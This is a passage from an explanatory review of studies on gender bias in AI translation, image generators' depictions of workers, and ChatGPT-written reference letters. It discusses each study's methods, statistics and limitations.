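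The counts in the table are better evidence than the main scores in *ConGA*, because they include only people whose gender is marked in the Italian. The main scores look far worse, with TowerInstruct reproducing only 35% of the feminine references in the English. But Italian usually drops subject pronouns, so many instances of "she" have no matching Italian word, and a missing pronoun doesn't show that the model failed to identify someone as a woman.

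In one translation, TowerInstruct gave the same person two genders. It translated "No, you're still dry, you're just being nice" with the feminine *asciutta* for "dry" and the masculine *bravo* for "nice". Scoring each sentence by a single job title would miss this kind of error. Both models are small and fairly old, so the percentages may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

### Whether any system leaves gender open

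A system can avoid specifying gender if the target language has a neutral wording. In Spanish, for example, it can translate "arrogant" as *arrogante*, which can describe anyone, instead of *altanera*, which describes a woman. *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice* (Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo, 2025) looks for such choices in the output of 21 systems that translated English into Icelandic, Czech or Spanish for a 2024 competition.

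The experiments compared sentences that differ only in whether the speaker's gender is known. In one version, a woman smiles and says "I think I'm talented"; in the other, the speaker is a narrator whose gender is not given. A system sensitive to this difference would use neutral wording more often in the second version. Many adjectives are neutral anyway, and about 39% of the Spanish translations were neutral even when the gender was known, so a high neutral share alone doesn't show that a system responded to the ambiguity.

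When "I" or "you" left the gender open, no system's share of neutral translations changed by more than about three percentage points. Instead, the share of masculine translations rose in 37 of the 46 combinations of system and language. In Spanish, GPT-4's masculine share rose from 33% to 56%, and its feminine share fell from 29% to 6%. The masculine share fell in the other nine combinations, and the feminine share of one Czech system, CUNI-MH, rose from 43% to 60%.

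The researchers also tried singular "they", which shows more clearly that the writer is avoiding "he" and "she". Only five of the 46 combinations produced noticeably more neutral wording, none of them in Spanish. The largest change was for Claude 3.5 in Icelandic, from 22% to 40% neutral. This increase came mostly from writing adjectives with both masculine and feminine endings, which still allows for only men and women.

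These results are from 2024 models, and the test covers only adjectives in short dialogues. It was meant to be easy, though, since a human translator could often find a neutral synonym. The researchers also tried a few sentences by hand in ChatGPT and Claude 3.7. When they simply asked for a translation, they got masculine forms, and they got neutral wording only after adding a reminder that gender isn't binary.

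Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, found a similar gap when they tested language models on translation from English into Spanish, German, Italian and Greek. The models could recognise when a neutral translation was appropriate but couldn't produce one consistently.

### How much of the masculine is grammar

Many of these results face a serious objection. In Spanish and French, the masculine is also the *unmarked* form, which speakers traditionally use for mixed groups and for people whose gender they don't know. A translator who writes *el médico* for a doctor of unspecified gender may be following this convention, not claiming that the doctor is a man. If so, a system that does the same has learned a grammatical convention, and it is a mistake to count its masculine forms as stereotypes.

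About 60% of the 363 Spanish sentences in the Basque project contained a masculine form with a general meaning, such as *los investigadores* for researchers of any gender. The Basque researchers think that this convention and the frequency of masculine forms in training data help explain their results. Rescigno and colleagues, by contrast, count a masculine form as masculine even when it may have a general meaning.

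The objection weakens the evidence from overall masculine shares. Every system favoured masculine forms for Basque job titles, but this does not by itself show that the systems stereotype. Neither does the use of masculine forms for jobs with no strong stereotype. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues sorted jobs by how male or female people had rated them in an earlier study. In French, Google Translate used masculine forms about 98% of the time for both the male and the neutral jobs, as would be expected under the convention.

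For the female jobs, however, its masculine share fell to 55%. Claude 3.5's fell from about 98% for the male jobs to 39% for the female jobs. A grammatical rule for people of unknown gender should apply equally to nurses and miners, so grammar alone can't explain the difference. The ratings date from 1975, but they still separated the jobs clearly. The same pattern was weaker in the Basque results, where nurses were mostly feminine but other jobs held mainly by women came out masculine.

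The convention also gives no excuse for errors when the source reveals the gender. TowerInstruct's accuracy on WinoMT depended on both the person's gender and the job:

| | Job fits the stereotype | Job goes against it |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86.5% | 58.4% |
| Women | 65.4% | 40.9% |

Accuracy for men falls by 28 points in jobs that people associate with women. A masculine default would explain why scores are lower for women, but not this drop, because it should help men equally in every job. Manna and colleagues give two examples from ChatGPT in September 2025. It translated a farmer referred to as "she" in English as the masculine *il contadino*, which a masculine default could explain, but it also translated a housekeeper referred to as "he" as the feminine *la governante*, which such a default could not explain.

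The dialogue test provides more evidence, because the convention doesn't fit a person who says "I". An Italian woman says *sono contenta* for "I'm happy", not *sono contento*, and Spanish works the same way. Dawkins and colleagues also added stereotyped adverbs to sentences such as "I think I'm smart", describing the speaker as talking "debonairly" or "demurely", though neither word determines the speaker's gender. In Spanish, one commercial service used feminine forms 12% of the time with stereotypically masculine adverbs and 36% with stereotypically feminine ones, while its share of gender-neutral translations stayed at 36%. The adverbs made little difference to some other systems' translations.

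Stereotyping also appears without translation, even when English grammar doesn't require a gender. In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite English texts as journalism or to make them funnier. When a text had no gendered pronouns, the models sometimes added "he" or "she" to match stereotypes, and they used "he" more often for jobs without a clear stereotype. The old English habit of using "he" for anyone may explain some of this, but it can't explain why Gemini turned a social worker of unspecified gender into "the nice lady".

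## Audits of generated pictures of workers

Generated pictures are more direct evidence of a gendered default than Spanish and French translations, because grammar may explain some of the masculine forms in those translations but can't explain why an image generator draws a man. Researchers measure this default with audits, which are template tests for image generators.

### How an audit works

For each job, an auditor runs a gender-neutral prompt many times and has people or software label the apparent gender of the worker in each picture. The auditor then compares women's share of the pictures with their share of the workforce in that job.

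Small decisions about method affect an audit's results. Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, found that the prompt "a surgeon" often produced a group of people, so they switched to "a portrait of a surgeon". Auditors also have to decide how to handle pictures that show nobody, or a man and a woman together.

The margin of about 10 percentage points for 100 pictures comes from the usual approximate formula for a 95% margin of error:

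margin = 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) / number of pictures)

When the share is near 50% in a sample of 100 pictures, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 100) = 0.098, or 9.8 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many pictures.

| Pictures of one job | Margin if the share is near 50% | Margin if the share is near 10% or 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 14 points | 8 points |
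| 100 | 10 points | 6 points |
| 200 | 7 points | 4 points |
| 400 | 5 points | 3 points |

If 12 out of 100 pictures of engineers show women, the generator's long-run share of women could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 18%, so the auditor can't tell whether it differs from the US workforce share of 16%. Comparing two generators is harder because both results are uncertain. When both shares are near 50%, a difference of less than about 14 points could be chance with 100 pictures from each generator.

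The formula covers only chance. A million pictures would not correct a prompt that hints at gender or software that mistakes women for men.

### The first audits

In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) tested OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and the first version of Stable Diffusion. They collected 50 pictures for each job and paid three people to label each picture, keeping a label if at least two agreed. They had to drop some jobs, such as garbage collector, for which the pictures mostly showed garbage containers.

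DALL-E 2 showed almost no women as CEOs or computer programmers, and Stable Diffusion showed almost all nurses and housekeepers as women. For these jobs, both systems' pictures were further from the actual share of women in the workforce than Google's image search results had been in 2020.

Both systems ranked jobs by women's share in roughly the right order. The correlation between women's share of the pictures and their share of the workforce was 0.84 for DALL-E 2 and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion. But most of the shares were wrong. DALL-E 2 came within five percentage points of the workforce figure for only eight of 43 jobs, and Stable Diffusion for seven. This test is strict with 50 pictures per job, because even a generator with exactly the right share for an evenly split job would fail about half the time by chance. Still, an accurate generator would have passed for many more than eight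 jobs.

Some errors favoured women. Stable Diffusion showed too many women as pilots and police officers, and 66% of its pictures for the prompt "person" showed women, compared with 30% of DALL-E 2's. DALL-E 2 also stereotyped personality, drawing only men for "intelligent", "rational" and "decisive", while women were at least half of the people it drew for "sensitive", "affectionate" and "supportive". This resembles the division between agentic and communal language.

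In the same year, journalists at Bloomberg labelled 5,100 Stable Diffusion pictures by hand. Women appeared in 7% of the pictures of doctors, although they make up 39% of US doctors, according to Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it*. *Stable Bias* (2023), by Luccioni and colleagues, covered 150 jobs and compared groups of pictures without assigning a gender to each person. Gupta and Brown summarise its result as pervasive male and white dominance. Developers have since replaced the models in all three audits.

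### Larger tests of open models

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used far more pictures in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They wrote 3,217 gender-neutral prompts about jobs, activities, places and objects. Five openly available models, three from the Stable Diffusion family and two from Flux, each produced 200 pictures per prompt, about 3.2 million in total. The researchers removed pictures that showed no clear gender or both men and women, which left about 2.3 million.

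Most of the 575 jobs came out almost entirely male. Across the five models, women averaged 96% of the people in nursing jobs and 1% in construction jobs. For 365 of the jobs, US statistics give women's share of the workforce, so the researchers could check whether each model increased the majority gender's share. The table recalculates their results separately for jobs held mostly by men and jobs held mostly by women:

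| Model | Men's jobs shown as more male than the workforce | Women's jobs shown as more female than the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Flux | 86% | 61% |
| Flux-Schnell | 88% | 63% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 85% | 53% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 79% | 42% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 82% | 41% |

All five models usually exaggerated male majorities, but the results for jobs with female majorities were mixed. Girrbach and colleagues write that the Stable Diffusion models reduced female majorities more often than they increased them, but in their own figures Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large increased them more often.

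The counts treat a smaller majority as a reduction in bias, which can mislead. If women make up 90% of an occupation but appear in only 10% of its pictures, the female share has shrunk, but the result isn't fairer. The counts also treat a rise from 96% to 97% the same as a rise from 60% to 100%.

The male default extended beyond job titles. Women appeared in about 34% of the pictures of ordinary work activities and 24% of those about money, but in 68% of the pictures of people doing laundry.

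Vandewiele and colleagues tested fewer jobs with more varied wording. They gave six open models prompts for five hospital jobs and labelled all 15,000 pictures themselves. The table shows how many of 100 pictures showed men when the prompt had no adjective before "portrait":

| Model | Nurse | Surgeon | Cardiologist | Hospital director | Paramedic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanImage 2.1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
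| HiDream-I1-dev | 0 | 100 | 99 | 72 | 100 |
| Qwen-Image | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0 | 98 | 99 | 99 | 79 |
| Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) | 0 | 100 | 97 | 84 | 82 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0 | 17 | 90 | 20 | 4 |

Across all prompts, including those with adjectives, the six models produced 3,000 pictures of nurses, none of which showed a man. About 13% of registered nurses in the United States are men, so a set matching that share would have had about 390 pictures of men.

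FLUX.1-dev was the exception in the other jobs. It drew surgeons, directors and paramedics mostly as women, and cardiologists mostly as men. Its pictures of surgeons weren't accurate either, since 83% of the surgeons were women, compared with about 17% in the United Kingdom and 22% in the United States. But its results show that a male default isn't inevitable in this kind of model.

### Four generations of Stable Diffusion

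In a comparison published in September 2026, Gupta and Brown tested whether newer models are fairer. They generated 8,000 pictures with four versions of Stable Diffusion, using five wordings for each of 20 jobs and making 20 pictures per wording with each version. DeepFace, a program that analyses faces, labelled 76.4% of the people as men, while the share of men in these jobs in the US workforce averages about 50%.

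Their title is *Newer Is Not Fairer*, but the answer depends on the measure. Besides the male share and the amplification gap, they use a "stereotype score", which is the distance between a job's male share and 50%. The last row of this table is calculated from their workforce figures:

| | Male share | Mean stereotype score | Mean amplification gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 | −27.1 points |
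| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 | −27.6 points |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 32.5 | −31.2 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 | −20.4 points |
| Exact match to the US workforce | about 50% | 31.0 | 0 points |

The newest model, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, has the lowest male share and the smallest gap. It does no better than the oldest model only on the stereotype score, which is a poor guide here. The score measures distance from equal shares, so it penalises a generator for showing that most firefighters are men. A generator that matched the workforce exactly would score 31.0, which is worse than both models.

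Progress was uneven. SDXL was worse than the two versions before it, and the improvement after SDXL was limited to some jobs. In the ten jobs historically associated with women, the male share fell from 65.5% to 45.2%, but in the ten associated with men, it fell only from about 97% to 95%. For pilots, it rose to 98%, from between 80% and 88% in the earlier versions.

These models date from 2022 to 2024, so the results can't show whether the generators on sale in 2026 are fairer. Gupta and Brown added a small test of OpenAI's GPT-image-1, with 20 pictures for each of five jobs. They report that 68.5% of the pictures showed men, which is impossible with 100 pictures because each one counts for one percentage point. Their figures for the separate jobs add up to 70 men: 16 programmers, 20 construction workers, 14 firefighters, 13 cleaners and 7 nurses.

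The open models showed men in 84.5% of their pictures for the same five jobs. GPT-image-1 looks less skewed, but Gupta and Brown say they chose those jobs because the open models' pictures stereotyped them most. Almost any other generator would tend to look better on a list chosen that way. Gupta and Brown also used only one of the five wordings for GPT-image-1.

### Models on sale in 2026

In January 2026, two of the best-known commercial image generators had opposite gender defaults. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image with four prompts that mention no job, generating 400 pictures per prompt with each model. Overall, 70.6% of the people GPT Image 1.5 drew were men, while 93.7% of those Gemini drew were women.

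| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

A generator can default to women for people in general and still draw men in stereotypically male jobs, so Gemini's result doesn't show that it would draw engineers as women.

The previous generation of commercial models followed job stereotypes closely. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) covers 75 jobs and includes GPT Image 1 and Google's Imagen 4. In the 25 stereotypically male jobs, each of these two models drew men 96% of the time. The standard deviation across jobs was 20 points, as it would be if 24 jobs showed only men and one showed only women. This suggests that there was only one picture per job, or that all the pictures of a job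 showed the same gender.

Across all 75 jobs and all the generators, however, men appeared 2.9 points less often than in global labour figures. The skew towards men in some jobs roughly cancelled out the skew towards women in others.

Midjourney, another commercial generator, still draws mostly men. When the prompt gave just a job's name, it drew a woman for 11 of 67 jobs, according to the dataset *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026). US statistics cover eight of those 11 jobs, and women hold most of the positions in all eight except newscaster. The count records one gender per job, so it doesn't measure how often Midjourney would draw the other.

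LawNext's *AI video tools depict lawyers and judges as women at far lower* (2026) reports the clearest recent figure for CEOs, from a study of four leading video generators by Kapwing, a video-editing company. The generators showed CEOs as men 89% of the time, and one, Hailuo Minimax, showed no women as lawyers. Across high-paying jobs, women's share in the videos averaged 8.67 percentage points below their real share. Gupta and Brown found a larger gap, but for different jobs and in a different medium.

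Open models still show strong gender stereotypes for some jobs. *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) generated 66,240 pictures of people in 92 roles with SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image. In all four models, 99% of nurses were women and at least 98% of politicians were men. Mechanics were men in 94% to 100% of pictures.

### Why audits of the same model disagree

Many differences between audits come from testing different models, but results can also conflict for what appears to be the same model. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) tested DALL-E 3 on 151 jobs and found about equal numbers of men and women. In *The Digital Mirror* (2025), which sorts jobs by women's share of the workers in Finland, DALL-E 3 showed women in only 3.2% of its pictures of gender-balanced jobs. For jobs that are more than 90% female, women were 47% of the people it drew. For Ideogram,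 another generator, the figures were 48% women in the balanced jobs and 98% in the mostly female ones.

Chance can't explain such a large difference. The prompts were different, and the system may have been too. Vandewiele and colleagues used only open models because commercial services can add hidden instructions to a prompt or change their settings without notice. "DALL-E 3" may therefore not behave the same way in two audits. For *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) instead generated pictures with DALL·E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion at two different times.

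Results for Flux models also vary widely between audits. Klassert and colleagues found that FLUX.1-dev drew more women than men, and Vandewiele and colleagues found the same for hospital jobs. But the Flux model tested by Girrbach and colleagues exaggerated the male majority in 86% of male-dominated jobs. The first two audits asked for a face or a portrait, while the third asked for "a person working as" something. Perhaps Flux draws more women in close-up portraits, but none of these audits tested that directly.

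### How much the wording matters

Swapping one near-synonym for another can change the result. GPT Image 1.5 drew men almost every time for "a human being" but only about a quarter of the time for "someone". Girrbach and colleagues tried "a person", "an individual", "someone", "a friend" and "a colleague" with their five open models and found only small differences on average, with "an individual" leaning slightly male. An auditor therefore can't assume that a change of wording that makes little difference with one generator will make little difference with another.

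Adjectives can have larger effects. In the hospital study, FLUX.1-dev drew men in 17% of its plain portraits of surgeons, 5% of its "beautiful" portraits and 67% of its "corporate" ones. Vandewiele and colleagues conclude that "beautiful" favours women and "corporate" favours men, but their full counts support the first claim much better than the second. Nurses were always drawn as women. Across the other 24 combinations of model and job, "beautiful" lowered the male share in 18 and never raised it. "Corporate" raised it in only seven, four of them from FLUX.1-dev, and lowered it in ten. For HiDream's hospital directors, "corporate" cut the male share from 72% to 25%.

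The setting seems to matter less, at least for strongly stereotyped jobs. Kolli and colleagues generated pictures of people in settings that suited their job and in unrelated ones. The share of women among nurses changed by no more than 5 percentage points in any of the four models.

They also report that 93% of links between a role and a visual feature were stable when the wording changed. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the average feature appeared in only about 1% of the pictures, and a statistical test would rarely detect a change in something so uncommon.

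Gupta and Brown argue that newer models are more sensitive to wording. In their data, the standard deviation of the male share across the five wordings rose from 9.6 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 13.3 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. But each wording had only 20 pictures per job, so chance alone can produce a standard deviation of about 11 points when men and women are evenly split, and less when they aren't. The newest model split the genders more evenly in women's jobs, so some of the increase may be noise. Gupta and Brown reused the same 20 random starting points for every wording, which may have reduced the noise but not necessarily eliminated it.

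Translating a prompt can make it less gender-neutral. Klassert and colleagues' basic German prompts used masculine job titles, such as *Buchhalter* for an accountant. Given these prompts, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Playground v2.5 drew men more than 80% of the time. German speakers can use such titles for people of any gender, but they may also reasonably be read as requests for a man. The results from this part of the audit may therefore reflect the prompts' wording as well as the models' gender defaults.

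Klassert and colleagues also described jobs without naming them, for example "a person who manages finances for others as a profession". These descriptions and prompts for groups of workers gave more even results than job titles in all five models and both languages.

### Errors in labelling gender

Three audits of SDXL's pictures of nurses found conflicting shares of men. Vandewiele and colleagues found none in 500 pictures, Kolli and colleagues found about 1%, and Gupta and Brown found 40%.

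Prompt wording is unlikely to explain the difference between the two audits. Kolli and colleagues used "a photo of a nurse", which was also one of Gupta and Brown's five prompts. If this prompt produced 1% men in both audits, Gupta and Brown's other four prompts would have to average about 50% men for their overall figure to be 40%.

Labelling errors are a more likely explanation, but they would have to be common. If only 1% of the nurses looked like men, DeepFace would have had to label about 39% of the women as men. It doesn't always make so many errors, and it labelled nearly all the people in Balestri's Gemini pictures as women. But those pictures were 1,024 pixels wide and mostly showed young white women. Gupta and Brown's open models produced pictures half as wide, which may have made the faces harder to classify.

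Gupta and Brown checked DeepFace's gender labels, but their sample was too small to settle how accurate the labels are. One of them reviewed 50 random pictures and agreed with DeepFace on 48. A random sample of that size from 20 jobs would include only two or three nurses. The result is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%. If the rate were that high and every error labelled a woman as a man, the overall male share would fall from 76% to about 62%. Men would still be the majority overall, but the finding that they outnumber women in pictures of women's jobs might not hold.

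Labelling software can also introduce stereotypes. It may label someone a woman because the picture shows a hospital ward and a nurse's uniform, without relying on the face. Girrbach and colleagues reduced this risk by cropping each picture to the person before using a model to label gender. In a separate test on real photographs, the model was right for 228 out of 229 people. Generated faces may be harder to label, but this is a much stronger check than Gupta and Brown's.

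Kolli and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label whole pictures, and they acknowledge that its assumptions about jobs could affect the labels. This is less of a concern for nurses, because the hand labels in the hospital study give almost the same result for image models from the same families.

None of these methods provides much information about non-binary people. When Girrbach and colleagues added "nonbinary" to the labelling model's options, it applied that label to 332 of about 5.7 million people. They looked at some of the pictures it had marked as unclear and mostly found blurred, distant or covered figures.

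### Which workforce figure to use

Audits that find similar gender patterns in generated pictures can reach different conclusions about whether the pictures exaggerate real imbalances. Klassert and colleagues compared pictures from five models with German employment figures and found no general amplification. For technical and engineering jobs, every model except Playground v2.5 produced a smaller share of men than in the German figures.

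Klassert and colleagues used broad sectors for their comparison, however, and the 151 jobs matched these only roughly. Within a sector such as healthcare, too many female nurses and too few female surgeons can cancel out in the average. They also had only four pictures per prompt from each model, too few to check individual jobs.

The right definition of "CEO" is open to debate, and the choice affects how generated pictures compare with the real workforce. About 11% of the CEOs shown by the video generators in Kapwing's study were women. That is 20 points below women's 31% share of all US chief executives, but close to their share of Fortune 500 CEOs, about 10%.

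## Experiments on reference letters and on ways to correct them

Referees in some fields described men and women differently long before they could use chatbots. *What's in a Name?* (Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues, 2024) summarises systematic reviews of letters for medical posts, in which men received more agentic language, such as "accomplished", and women more communal language, such as "compassionate". Other studies it cites found that women's letters mentioned personal life more often and contained more faint praise, such as "She can do the job" instead of "She is the best for the job".

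The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) report in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* that a review of letters for orthopaedic surgery found no significant bias against women. *Linguistic Analysis of Racial and Gender Biases in Letters of Recommendation* reports no significant gender difference overall in 431 letters for neurology applicants. Professors used more gendered language for men, but this was one of many subgroup comparisons.

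Most real reference letters are private, and Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, couldn't find a large public collection. Language models therefore probably learn gendered description more from templates, biographies and other writing about men and women than from actual letters.

### A bare request for Kelly and Joseph

Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, ran an early experiment that many later studies cite. They first tested ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and gave it very little information. Each request specified a name and gender (Kelly, female, or Joseph, male), one of five ages and one of twelve occupations, such as student, chef or writer. This produced 120 letters, 60 for each name.

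They compared word choice with an odds ratio. For an adjective, the formula is:

odds ratio = (uses of the word in men's letters / uses of all other adjectives in men's letters) ÷ (the same fraction for women's letters)

Suppose "confident" accounts for 60 of the 10,000 adjectives in men's letters and 40 of the 10,000 in women's. The odds are 60 / 9,940 = 0.00604 for men and 40 / 9,960 = 0.00402 for women, so the odds ratio is 0.00604 / 0.00402 = 1.5. A word is more typical of men's letters if its ratio is above 1 and of women's if it is below 1.

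A sample of 120 letters is too small to compare single words, so Wan and colleagues grouped words into nine lists:

| Word list | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Masculine | 1.25 |
| Agentic | 1.18 |
| Ability | 1.08 |
| Leadership | 1.07 |
| Standout | 1.06 |
| Professional | 1.00 |
| Communal | 0.91 |
| Feminine | 0.85 |
| Personal | 0.84 |

The ratio for every list except "professional" is in the direction the stereotype predicts. But the ratios have no margins of error, and with 60 letters per name, a ratio of 1.06 or 1.08 could be due to chance. The test also can't separate the effect of gender from the effect of these two particular names.

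### The same biography under two names

In the larger experiment, Wan and colleagues gave the models biographical information to use in the letters. They took two paragraphs about each person's life and career from Wikipedia biographies, mostly of actors, comedians, writers and other entertainers. They made a male and a female version of each biography, with new names and matching pronouns. ChatGPT wrote letters for all 6,028 versions, or 3,014 pairs. Alpaca, an openly available model, produced 4,228 usable letters. Its other outputs were empty, repetitive or not letters.

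Some of the most distinctive words fit the stereotype. ChatGPT's list included "expert" and "integrity" for men, and "beauty", "warm" and "emotional" for women. Others don't, such as "humble", "generous" and "kind" for men and "trailblazer" for women. Odds ratios can also rank rare words highly, because a word that appears only three times in letters for men and once in letters for women gets a ratio of about 3. This probably explains why "orange" is one of Alpaca's ten most distinctive adjectives for men.

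The evidence on style is stronger. Wan and colleagues used three classifiers (models that sort text into categories) to label each sentence as formal or informal, positive or negative, and agentic or communal. They compared the percentages for men and women with a *t* statistic, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error.

A *t* statistic shows how clearly a difference stands out from chance, but it grows with the number of letters, so it doesn't show how large the difference is. The size, in standard deviations, can be worked out from the number of letters. For agentic sentences in ChatGPT's letters, it is:

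10.47 × √(2 / 3,014) = 0.27

| Men's letters compared with women's | ChatGPT, *t* | ChatGPT, size | Alpaca, *t* | Alpaca, size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More agentic | 10.47 | 0.27 | 8.42 | 0.26 |
| More positive | 5.93 | 0.15 | 1.47 | 0.05 |
| More formal | 1.48 | 0.04 | 3.04 | 0.09 |

(The Alpaca sizes assume that half of its usable letters were for men.) The agentic difference is very unlikely to be due to chance in either model, but it is small. In a random pair of ChatGPT's letters, one for a man and one for a woman, the man's would be more agentic about 58% of the time. The other differences are even smaller, and two of them are not significant at the usual 5% level.

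The agency classifier is a weak point, because it labelled only 66% of new sentences correctly when Wan and Chang later tested it. Random errors would make the measured difference smaller than the real one. But the classifier may also have learned to treat "she" as a sign of communal language, which would create a difference where none exists. Swapping the pronouns in finished letters and classifying them again would show whether it had.

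### Whether invented details add bias

Letters usually contain information that isn't in the biography, and Wan and colleagues tested whether these additions make the bias worse. They used another model to check each sentence against the biography, and counted unsupported sentences as invented. They then compared the invented sentences with the whole letter.

They conclude that both models amplify gender bias when they invent details. Their own figures don't support this. For men, they tested only whether the invented sentences were *more* formal, positive and agentic than the whole letter. For women, they tested only whether the invented sentences were *less* so. Several of these tests gave a *p*-value of 1.00, which in a one-sided test is strong evidence of a difference in the opposite direction. Reading all twelve results this way gives the same pattern for both genders:

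| Invented sentences compared with the whole letter | ChatGPT, men | ChatGPT, women | Alpaca, men | Alpaca, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | More | More | Less | Less |
| Positive | More | More | More | More |
| Agentic | Less | Less | Less | Less |

The invented sentences differ from the rest of the letter, but in the same direction for men and women. This is unsurprising, because a biography lists achievements, and a model that pads it out will tend to add general praise. The invented sentences could still be more biased, but showing that would require directly comparing their gender gap with the gap in the rest of the letter.

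### Two hundred names and six requests

Kaplan and colleagues varied the names and the wording much more. They used the 100 most popular male and 100 most popular female names in the United States over the past century. In May and June 2023, research assistants gave ChatGPT, again using GPT-3.5, six requests for each name and collected one letter per request. They added 100 letters for James and 100 for Mary, for a total of 1,400.

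They analysed the letters with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that reports what percentage of a text's words appear in each of its dictionaries. They used 22 of its standard measures and built six new dictionaries, including an agentic and a communal one based on research on human-written letters. They also corrected for the number of comparisons, because with so many tests some would come out significant by chance.

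The results for agentic words depended on the request:

| Letter requested for | Agentic words | Communal words |
|---|---|---|
| A research position | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| A research position in Colorado | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| An early career award | More for men | No significant difference |
| An outstanding biological scientist award | More for women | More for women |
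| A kind colleague award | More for men | More for women |
| A hardworking and compassionate colleague award | More for women | More for women |

Results for the communal stereotype were fairly consistent, with three in the expected direction and none against it. Agentic words gave mixed results, with men receiving more of them on two requests and women on two others. Longer requests seem to have reversed the difference, but Kaplan and colleagues couldn't explain why. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 review, nevertheless cites the experiment as evidence that men's letters contained more agentic terms.

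The significant differences were larger than the difference in the biography experiment. With 100 letters for each gender, a difference had to reach about 0.28 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level, even before the correction.

The largest and most consistent difference was in "clout", a LIWC score for language that sounds confident and high in status. Women's letters scored higher on five of the six requests, and Kaplan and colleagues call the effect consistently strong, by which they mean more than 0.6 standard deviations. They suggest that it reflects a paternalistic tone in writing about women. A simpler explanation may be pronoun use. The clout formula adds up social words, which in LIWC include "he" and "she", and women's letters contained more personal pronouns on four of the requests. Writing "she" instead of repeating "Emily" can therefore raise the score without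 making the letter sound more authoritative.

In the letters for the early career award, women's names as a group received fewer agentic words than men's, but Mary received more than James. One pair of names can evidently give the opposite result from 200 names, which weakens the comparison of Kelly with Joseph.

### Which experiment held the record constant

Only the biography experiment gave the man and the woman the same record. Kaplan and colleagues supplied a name and the purpose of the letter, so ChatGPT had to invent a career. For the early career award, it credited Nicholas with groundbreaking discoveries and Abigail with a positive attitude and a willingness to help others. This is stereotyping, but it differs from describing the same achievements in different words. A referee would have to replace Nicholas's invented discoveries with real ones before sending the letter, but might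 keep the adjectives.

The biography experiment is therefore the better evidence on whether models describe men and women with equal records in the same way. However, it used only one form of request for each type of model. Kaplan and colleagues found that a change of wording could reverse the agentic difference, so the 0.27 might have been larger, smaller or negative with another request. The biographies were also mostly of entertainers, who rarely need the kind of letter that a student or a junior doctor does.

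### Tests of newer models

Other models of that period showed similar patterns in related tasks. In *Gender Bias in LLM-generated Interview Responses*, Kong, Lee and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude answer common interview questions for applicants to 60 jobs. Answers for men contained more language about achievement and risk, while answers for women contained more about emotions and other people. The differences were consistent across the three models and five questions.

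The evidence for newer models is weaker, but it suggests little difference between letters for women and men. In October 2025, Mao and colleagues asked ChatGPT, by then running GPT-5, for letters recommending applicants for training in orthopaedic surgery. They wrote 30 requests describing different relationships between a mentor and an applicant, and used each request for both "Hannah" and "Eric". Agentic words made up 2.11% of Hannah's letters and 2.15% of Eric's, or about 6.5 words per letter for both. Communal words averaged about 2.7 per letter for both.

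Of the 30 measures that could reveal bias, three showed a difference that was significant at the 5% level. Hannah's letters had more personal pronouns, more auxiliary verbs such as "can", and more words about communication. Mao and colleagues describe these differences as systematic, but chance alone would produce one or two such results in 30 tests. None of the three would remain significant after the correction that Kaplan and colleagues used.

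Mao and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the name "Alex" and changed only the pronouns. All three differences disappeared, but the letters for women now used more "prosocial" words, such as "dependable" and "loyal". This new difference wouldn't survive the correction either. If GPT-5 had a stable habit of describing women differently, the same differences should have appeared both times.

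This doesn't prove that GPT-5 is unbiased. With 30 pairs, the study could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, and the gap in ChatGPT's biography letters from 2023 was about half that size. The study also used only one pair of gendered names, and ChatGPT has since switched to newer models.

*Gender and Racial Bias in AI-Generated Letters of Recommendation*, presented at a conference in April 2026, reports that ChatGPT's letters for fictional students differed when details as small as a surname were changed. Randomness in how ChatGPT generates text can cause such differences by itself, so they are evidence of gender bias only if they correlate with gender across many letters.

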